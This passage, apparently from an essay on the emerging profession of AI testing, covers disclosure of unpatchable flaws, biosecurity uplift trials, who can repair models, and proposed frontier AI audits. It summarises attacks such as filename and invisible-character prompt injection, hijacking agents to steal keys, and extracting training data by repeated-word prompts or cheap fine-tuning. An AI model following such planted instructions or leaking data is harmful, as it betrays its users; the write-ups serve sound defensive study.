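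It is harder to decide what counts as one instance of a flaw in a bare model. Microsoft's incident responders generated 100 variants of one reported flaw, which could be counted as one vulnerability or a hundred. In conventional software, inputs that trigger the same faulty line of code usually count as one bug. Two wordings of a jailbreak have no faulty line in common, and a repair may stop one but not the other. The proposal therefore works better for agents, which have products and permissions around them, than for a chatbot that says something it shouldn't.

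The number of closed instances would also be a poor measure of safety. A company might close fifty prompt injections in a year while the next one remained as easy to find as the first. The record for a class of failures should include a failure rate, which testers measure again whenever the model or the product changes. Sinha and colleagues also expect disclosing unpatchable flaws to take longer and involve more parties.

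### Living with a known flaw

If a flaw has no patch, organisations are more likely to leave a system online with a known vulnerability, as Musser and colleagues predicted in 2023. Someone then has to decide how much failure is tolerable and keep checking that the system stays within that limit. Amer and colleagues propose that the policy state which errors are acceptable and at what rate, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. The ticket for the curl bug could close once the long hostname stopped working, but a ticket for prompt injection in a payment agent would need an owner and a date for the next review.

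The system also needs monitoring between reviews. David C advises deployers to log enough to notice suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed requests to a tool may be an early warning. Fogel adds that an attack on an agent can unfold within minutes, so the monitoring software must be able to stop the agent without waiting for a person. Vassilev wants red teams to search for new attacks continually and developers to update their guardrails after each discovery, until finding another attack costs more than attackers can spend. That goal makes sense whether or not one accepts his proof, but attackers' budgets and the price of their AI tools change.

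Each update also needs to be tested for old failures. Cisco recommends holding back a new model for review if its failure rate on the most successful kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points. The threshold is a judgement, and a stricter company might choose one point, but any such rule gives testers work with every release.

Most of this work would be familiar to people who defend company networks, who watch for intrusions around the clock and keep registers of risks that their managers have accepted. It is less like the work of a bug hunter, who reports a flaw, collects a reward and moves on. The need for lasting mitigation should therefore create steady jobs for people who test and monitor the same systems for years. These testers may tell a bank that attackers will hijack its payment agent in 2 per cent of attempts, but the bank, which will bear at least some of the losses,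 decides whether to run the agent anyway.

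## Judging failures that need biologists and chemists

If a prompt injection works on a bank's payment agent, the bank can tell because the money is gone. Most proof in security is this direct. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and running a working one shows that the vulnerability exists. Anyone who doubted the report about curl could reproduce the overflow.

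Suppose instead that a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The tester has shown that the safeguards failed, but not that the answer is dangerous. It may contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment, be correct but useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, or be in a textbook that any university library lends. A virologist can settle some of these doubts by reading the answer, but others would require an experiment. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the same problem in medical research. Researchers in mathematics and programming can check a solution at almost no cost, often as soon as it appears, whereas each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik is writing about useful discoveries, and dangerous advice is even harder to check because nobody should run the experiment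 needed to confirm that it works.

### Experts, written tests and trials

In the simplest method, expert probing, biologists or chemists question a model as an attacker might, then judge how accurate and useful its answers are. They can follow up on anything suspicious and catch errors that a layman would act on. But they also ask better questions than a layman would, so the answers they get may be a poor guide to what a layman would get. Their scores are also opinions, and another panel might score the same answers differently.

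Written tests make the judgement easier to repeat. Specialists write questions with agreed answers, and other specialists take the test to provide a baseline. One widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. But in a separate study by the company Scale AI, biology novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28 per cent. The studies may have used different models, so the gap is only suggestive, but users who can't tell which answer to believe seem to lose much of the benefit of a model's accuracy.

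Test questions also tend to be tidier than experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in routine work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents the information available to the laboratory at the time and asked what it should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 40 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This matters for misuse because it usually takes an expert to supply such a hint.

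None of these tests measures uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. An uplift trial tries to measure it by giving a model to one group but not to a similar group, then comparing their work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The auditing firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

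With groups this small, one or two talented people can decide the result. Even a large trial of this kind would only show whether a model helps people write plans, some of which would fail when first tried. To learn whether a model helps with the practical work, researchers have to give people a laboratory to work in.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, they randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models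 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Each worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

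The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The models seemed to help on some other measures. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

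After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a person with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a person without one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models reducing the success rate by about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85 per cent. Because the analysis was not part of the original plan, it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

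The tasks were much harder than anyone expected, which is why so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The trial is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn any novice into a competent virologist, since 73 of the 77 people who had them did not finish.

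People also disagree about how much uplift is worth worrying about. The pooled estimate for the three central tasks was that using a model increased novices' success rate by about a third. If that is right, 87 of every thousand novices would succeed with a model, compared with 66 without one. That would be a disappointing gain for a laboratory course, but 21 more people per thousand might matter a great deal if each could kill thousands. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so those 21 people would still be far from having a weapon.

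Whether newer models would do better depends on why the participants failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how gained from practice, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show what a written answer can only describe. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of Hong's co-authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analysed the transcripts for SecureBio and the think tank RAND, and also found that the advice was frequently incorrect. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

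Better advice could change the result a lot if wrong advice stopped many of the participants, but it would change little if tacit knowledge was the only obstacle. Nobody can tell which is true from the advice alone, because the trial showed that good answers on a screen can still leave people far from a finished experiment, so newer models need new trials. Those trials will have trouble keeping up with new models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while Hong and colleagues were still running their trial, and they published the results six months after it ended.

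### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

A developer has to judge a model before each release, with whatever evidence it has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

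In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, so it assumes that its most capable models have. It adds protections such as filters that check conversations as they happen. This is a sensible response to evidence as uncertain as Hong's, but the filters get in the way of legitimate biologists. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations whose research is held up can apply to a verification programme.

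The finding on CB-2 required judgement, and much of it rests on tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept it below the threshold. Panels of experts and non-experts from inside and outside the company questioned Mythos 5.1 about every stage of developing a weapon, then scored how much it helped and how feasible the results were. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours on a defensive problem, resistance to engineered pathogens. Anthropic also ran automated tests. For the panels and trials, it used some results from a version without safeguards, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is, though even that version occasionally refused.

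Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, judged its own accuracy poorly and tended to make mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Such mistakes make the model less useful to an attacker. They also make the finding depend on the panel's expertise, since less expert members would have missed them and rated the model more highly.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. For Opus 5.5, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and the non-profit METR, which measures what AI models can do. But METR (2026) examined whether the model would speed up AI research, not what it could do in biology. METR had ten business days of access and did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary.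 The results from Reilly and colleagues offer some independent support, because an agent that rarely picks the right next experiment has poor strategic judgement. However, their tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, and the effect of the hints suggests that this weakness matters less when an expert is in charge.

Outsiders can test the safeguards more easily, since they need only ordinary access to the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts that the organisation regularly sends to many models. Experts with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them into topics that models should restrict, topics for verified researchers and topics for everyone. In early November 2026 the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent, so figures from the day of release can go out of date within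 weeks. Even a perfect record of refusals wouldn't show how much the model could help someone who got past the safeguards.

Anthropic also wrote the thresholds. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that an earlier definition covered significant help with new weapons in general, while the current one covers only the replacement of scarce experts. Under the new wording, a model could greatly speed up a competent team and stay below CB-2. Anthropic answers that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic may be right, but the panel's verdict depends heavily on which question the company asks it.

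### Why so little of this is public

An information hazard is accurate information that can do harm by spreading. Details of a software flaw are hazardous only for a while, because an exploit for curl becomes less useful as people install the patch. Accurate advice on making a pathogen stays dangerous, so coordinated disclosure, which ends in publication, works badly for it. A tester who gets such advice from a model can tell the developer, and perhaps the government, but can't responsibly post the transcript as proof. Biologists who test models therefore mostly can't pressure developers the way hackers on Bugtraq could pressure Microsoft, by embarrassing it in public until it fixed its products.

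Other people therefore decide what the public may see. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks before allowing Hong and colleagues to publish. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's overall assessment of its models. Some secrecy is clearly necessary, but developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, and readers can't easily tell which reason explains a particular omission.

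The law limits testing as well as publication. A security researcher may attack her own copy of curl, but a chemist may not make a nerve agent to find out whether a model's instructions work. In the United States, possessing certain pathogens without registering with the government can be a crime. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did, and judge how well success with the substitute predicts success with the real agent.

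There are also few people to do the work. Anthropic defines the experts who matter for CB-2 as among a small number in the world. Newcomers can't train themselves the way hackers did. Someone preparing for the OSCP exam can break into practice machines at home, but there is no safe equivalent for weapons, and most useful practice in biology needs a supervised laboratory.

### Cars, insulin pumps and chemical plants

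Security people can reply that they have always needed help from other fields. A tester who takes control of an insulin pump needs a doctor to say what dose would be dangerous. A tester who can close a valve in a chemical plant needs an engineer to say whether the plant would shut down safely or explode. Security already has specialist branches for medical devices, vehicles and industrial plants, and testing AI models could become another.

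The comparison works better for testing safeguards than for judging how dangerous a model's answers are. A biologist can list the forbidden topics, and security testers can then spend weeks looking for ways around the filters. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Engineers had to work out the repair, but anyone could see that strangers shouldn't be able to do this. People who test pumps and industrial plants can also show that they have taken control before they ask a specialist how bad the consequences would be. But if someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets four pages on a pathogen, a specialist has to say whether there is any danger at all.

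Some of the work is closer to drug testing than to security testing, because nobody has to get past the model's safeguards. To judge CB-2, Anthropic removed the safeguards itself and assessed what the model could do.

### Whose judgement decides

Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists and virologists, which would leave the security team in charge. That is reasonable for testing whether attackers can get past a filter. But when the question is whether a model could help to make a weapon, the biologist or chemist should have the deciding opinion, and AI specialists should advise on how to get the best performance from the model. At Anthropic, neither group makes the final decision. Outside experts contribute to risk determinations, but the company makes them, so in Abbott's terms the biologists have so far won only the right to advise.

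No established credential covers the whole job. Anthropic and SecureBio both mention their experts' doctorates, and a doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone can spot a bad protocol. It is weaker evidence that the person knows where novices go wrong or what a weapons programme would need, and even leading experts did badly on SecureBio's test. Trials also require skills such as random assignment, blind assessment and the statistics of rare successes, which people who run clinical trials learn but most virologists and hackers do not. The OSCP, a penetration-testing certificate, covers none of this. Employers therefore have good reason to fill jobs on biological and chemical failures with biologists and teach them about language models, rather than try to teach virology to penetration testers.

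## Who is able to repair the model

A virologist may judge that a model's answer is dangerous, and a penetration tester may show how an attacker would get it, but for most models that companies sell, only the developer can change the model.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer holds the model's parameters, so it can retrain the model, and it can change the filters that every customer's requests pass through. A deployer cannot change the model itself, but it can rewrite its own instructions to the model, add filters, limit what the model can reach, switch to another company's model or withdraw the product. A user can complain and keep the model away from sensitive accounts.

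A deployer's size makes little difference to whether it can repair the model. Microsoft has built products on OpenAI's models and is one of OpenAI's largest investors, but it tells bounty hunters who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report the flaw to OpenAI.

Finders can also have trouble working out who is responsible for a flaw. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a programming assistant that was open to prompt injection through a file's name. Tenable, a security company, first wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025. GitHub directed it to a bounty portal, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public, with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Microsoft opened a case that day, but the vendor eventually answered that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature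 that asks users whether they trust a folder of code, should mitigate it. That left the repair to the user, who probably hasn't read every file name in the folder.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain their own copy, so an outsider who finds a failure can also try to repair it. But the developer can't fix or recall the copies people already have. Sinha and colleagues add that attackers can examine every part of such a model for flaws.

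Nobody can recall old copies of curl or of an open-weight model. But people who run curl want the patched version, because an unpatched overflow endangers their own machines. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write malware would rather have a copy without safeguards, and can make one by training the model further.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and developers train them not to recite it. Undoing that training can be very cheap. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples for about $3, and the share of its replies that contained memorised text rose from 0.3 to 23.7 per cent. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which OpenAI can restrict. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2, with a smaller effect, and Meta has no such control over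 the copies on other people's computers.

### Open source, closed products and cloud services

Anyone can write a patch for open-source software such as curl, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it and users have to install it. Only Microsoft can patch a closed product such as Windows, but its customers decide when to install the update and how to configure their machines. The provider of a cloud service such as webmail writes the repair and applies it for every customer at once, often without telling them. Customers control little beyond their own data, settings and accounts.

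Developers of open-weight models can't accept outside repairs as easily as developers of open-source software can. Stenberg can read a patch of a few lines before he adds it to curl. A retrained model may differ from the original in billions of numbers, which nobody can check by reading, so the developer would have to test the whole model again.

A model that runs on its developer's servers most resembles a cloud service. Microsoft treats its Copilot assistants partly this way. It now grades flaws in Copilot on the severity scale it uses for online services, according to *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). It also kept a separate scale for AI systems, presumably because the online services scale didn't cover everything.

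Security staff still had plenty of work after companies moved to the cloud. Providers secure the service itself, but customers decide who can log in and what each person can see, and they often make mistakes, such as leaving private files open to the public. Companies therefore employ people to check permissions, read logs and test the applications they build on the service. Those that use a hosted model need people to do the same work around it. Someone has to decide which mailboxes an agent can read and which payments need a person's approval, then test whether those limits hold.

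GitHub rewards this kind of testing. A prompt injection may earn a reward if it has a concrete effect on security, such as exposing one customer's data to another or taking an unauthorised action. GitHub pays nothing for a report showing only that hidden text can influence Copilot's output. A deployer's own staff can often repair failures with such security effects outside the model and check the repair.

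The comparison is weaker for anything inside the model. A cloud storage folder that a customer marks as private should stay private until someone changes the setting, but a model that a deployer instructs to keep a document private will only usually do so. A deployer's most dependable controls are therefore the ones it would use for any other cloud service.

### A calendar entry called "Meeting"

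Hackers on Bugtraq could pressure Microsoft because Microsoft was able to fix the flaws they published. The mbgsec blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that this no longer holds for prompt injection. Blocking one prompt does little for users, because another that works often turns up the same day, so private reports mostly create an illusion of security. This is a good reason to tell users about the risk. Publishing can't produce a patch, but it may still get users a filter or a tighter permission.

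A developer can also reply that there is nothing to fix. In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, of the security company FireTail, reported that Google's Gemini was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, an attack that uses characters a model can read but a screen doesn't display. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, his account under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks to the victim like "Meeting". When Gemini reads out the event, it also takes in the hidden characters, which an attacker can use to impersonate someone else.

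Google declined to fix a Gemini vulnerability that relies on invisible characters. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company's view was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. This view has some merit, because a con artist can also lie in visible text, and removing invisible characters wouldn't stop that.

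Markopoulos argues that people trust Gemini as a personal assistant that reads their calendars and email. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google left the responsibility with the user, but users can't guard against text they can't see. In FireTail's tests, DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, so a developer can apparently prevent at least this version of it. FireTail benefits when such flaws look serious, and Google benefits when they look minor. I find Markopoulos's side more convincing, particularly for an assistant that can act on what it reads, but only Google can change how Gemini handles hidden text.

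Companies give the same answer about ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports a dispute over MCP, the standard Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. OX Security researchers found that user input could flow straight into commands that a computer would run. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. But developers who built on MCP could attempt a repair in their own software. One project, Flowise, added a filter, although flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* says it didn't work.

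Developers also decide which reports to reward. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on users other than the attacker. This rule sensibly excludes people who only get their own chatbot to swear. It also seems to exclude someone who gets advice on making a weapon, since the victims may never have used Copilot.

Even when a company accepts a report, it may not tell its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from all three companies and stole the secret keys that give access to other services. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so customers using older versions had no official warning.

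### One flaw at two companies

Guan had to deal with three companies because each had its own version of the flaw. A researcher may have to deal with several companies even when the first responds well. In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT recite its training data, which they describe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked it to repeat the word "poem" forever, it drifted into other text after several hundred repetitions, and some of that text matched web pages word for word. About $200 worth of requests produced more than 10,000 memorised passages. Automated tools later found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs.

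The researchers followed the usual procedure for software by telling OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and giving it 90 days before they published. At that time they knew of no other company's model with the same flaw.

OpenAI added a filter, but it was incomplete. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* explains that Dropbox engineers, who were reviewing OpenAI's models for use in the company's products, got around the filter by repeating a sequence of several tokens instead of a single token. Dropbox reported this to OpenAI in January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw and made further repairs. Dropbox could diagnose the problem but needed OpenAI to fix the model.

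Google released Gemini after the first paper came out. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted off task in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts and reproduced text from 23 training documents. This leak was much smaller than ChatGPT's, but OpenAI's repairs did nothing to prevent it. Applications that share libcurl can all use one patch, whereas each AI developer must look for the flaw in its own models and devise its own repair.

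Sinha and colleagues had this leak in mind when they argued for better coordination, but a lack of information was probably not the main problem. The attack was already public, and seven of the ten researchers who first described it were affiliated with Google DeepMind. A warning is less useful when nobody understands the cause, and the 2025 paper still calls for research into why models drift this way.

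### Permission to test

Anyone can download curl and attack their own copy without asking permission, but a researcher testing a hosted model needs an account, which the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of the research that uncovers jailbreaks. It also reported cases of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

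Some researchers responded by choosing tamer attacks. Others used models such as Llama 2, which they could run on their own machines. This evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had decided to do such research, so it shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were. It also leaves out anyone the rules deterred from doing the research at all.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal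 against a suspension. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters when a test might produce illegal images.

Attackers may claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what people did, so anyone who misused the model would lose that protection. This seems right for lawsuits but is less reassuring for account access, because an attacker may have the answer they wanted before anyone reviews their conduct. Approving researchers in advance deals with this better, but it adds some delay and risks letting the people with the best connections in first.

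They also wanted someone other than the company to have a say in what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so a tester who had embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill.

Developers have adopted only part of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. More than a year later, Sinha and colleagues were still criticising leading providers' usage policies on this point. Bounty programmes for AI products permit some testers to look for flaws, but mostly the kinds the company chooses to pay for.

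### Accountants and crash investigators

In Abbott's terms, outside testers can diagnose a failure and do some of the inference, but they depend on the developer for treatment. This may not prevent them from forming a profession, because some occupations have a great deal of authority without repairing anything. Auditors examine a company's books, but the company's directors are responsible for correcting them. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to change a part.

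The law lets auditors demand a company's records and lets crash investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The people they investigate also can't easily dismiss the diagnosis, because a company doesn't write the accounting standards its auditor applies, and nobody can call a plane crash expected behaviour. Others then act on the findings. Banks may refuse to lend to a company whose auditor won't approve its accounts, and the aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft.

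Most outside AI testers have none of these advantages. Google could end its dispute with Markopoulos by deciding that the problem wasn't a security bug. The developer's control over access and diagnosis therefore seems a bigger obstacle to a profession than its control over repairs. Laws or agreements that gave outsiders access could reduce that obstacle.

Accountants and crash investigators aren't fully independent either. Companies pay their own auditors, and crash investigators rely on the manufacturer's engineers to explain how the aircraft works. But when crash investigators recommend a stronger bolt, they usually know that the manufacturer can make one. No law could give AI testers that assurance. They can recommend that a model stop obeying hidden instructions, but no developer has yet fully achieved this.

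## The prediction of an auditing profession

Someone who can't repair a model may still be able to tell others whether to trust it. A hospital that wants to use a language model has to rely on the developer's claims about failure rates, filters and tests for dangerous knowledge. The developer has a reason to make these claims sound good, and it keeps some of its evidence secret for both safety and commercial reasons. The hospital would benefit from an assessment by someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the developer. If outsiders gain authority by providing such assessments, AI testing will develop more like accountancy than bug hunting.

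For this to happen, developers must show outsiders the evidence, and buyers, insurers or governments must stop accepting developers' word alone. Even then, it follows only that somebody will do the auditing. Accounting firms, law firms, security consultancies or civil servants could take the work before a new occupation forms.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for an auditing profession. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The plan covers companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems or products, including METR, Apollo Research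 and UL Solutions. Like Sinha and colleagues, who want security teams to do AI red-teaming, they are partly claiming jurisdiction for their own kind of organisation.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead. A developer may offer the public a well-behaved model while its staff use a riskier one with wider permissions. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. It may protect its public service well but guard the model's parameters badly, so that a thief could run the model without filters. Auditors would therefore look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, as well as at its models. Records of hardware use can reveal a large training run that the company hasn't mentioned.

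### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels measure confidence in that conclusion rather than safety, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026.

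| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some access to the model's internals; staff interviews and decision records | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
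| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, processes and relevant staff | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access; surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

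At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests, ask staff how decisions are made in practice, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1.

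Neither of these levels would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors. That takes AAL-3 or AAL-4, and AAL-4 is strict enough that governments might use it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The audits that companies can buy soonest are therefore least useful to people who distrust those companies. They would still help catch carelessness, such as a team skipping a promised test before a release.

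An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and want the conclusion to lapse when those change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as how the company handles incidents, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a certificate. A strict rule might cancel certificates every week, while a loose one might leave them in force after the model had changed substantially.

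### What auditors would take from finance and security

The basic arrangement comes from finance, where an outsider studies a company's secrets and publishes a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues compare a model's system card to a company's financial statements, and the model's safeguards to internal controls, the procedures that keep mistakes and theft out of the accounts. Financial auditors also distinguish error from fraud, because fraud takes much more work to detect, and the plan's division between the lower and higher levels follows that distinction. They also learn that their duty to investors and the public comes before their duty to the client who pays them.

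AI auditors could adopt the methods of penetration testers, who attack a system instead of checking it against a list, combine small weaknesses into a serious attack, and help the company fix what they find before testing again. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of testing at the centre of audits for misuse and security. They note that although a successful break-in shows that the defences are weak, a failed one doesn't show that they would stop a hostile state with more time and skill. Similarly, it is hard to rule out a rare model failure with a few hundred trials.

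A lead auditor would coordinate security testers, biologists and other specialists, and take responsibility for the conclusion. In Abbott's terms, the lead auditor would hold the jurisdiction, and the security testers would work under it. The proposed accreditation starts with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and then adds endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the certificate could still do limited technical work, so a penetration tester could attack the model right away but would need further training to lead the audit.

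### An annual audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The earlier laws mostly had developers assess themselves and publish the results (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is no more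 than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. The law will therefore work best on companies that worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The law firm Akerman explains that auditors under the Illinois law will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer that promises little will find this easier, just as a vendor with a vague model card has fewer flaws to answer for. Brundage and colleagues anticipate this problem and want auditors to apply outside standards too. The Illinois law does address part of the access problem. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 notes that the bill sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting and publishing their results.

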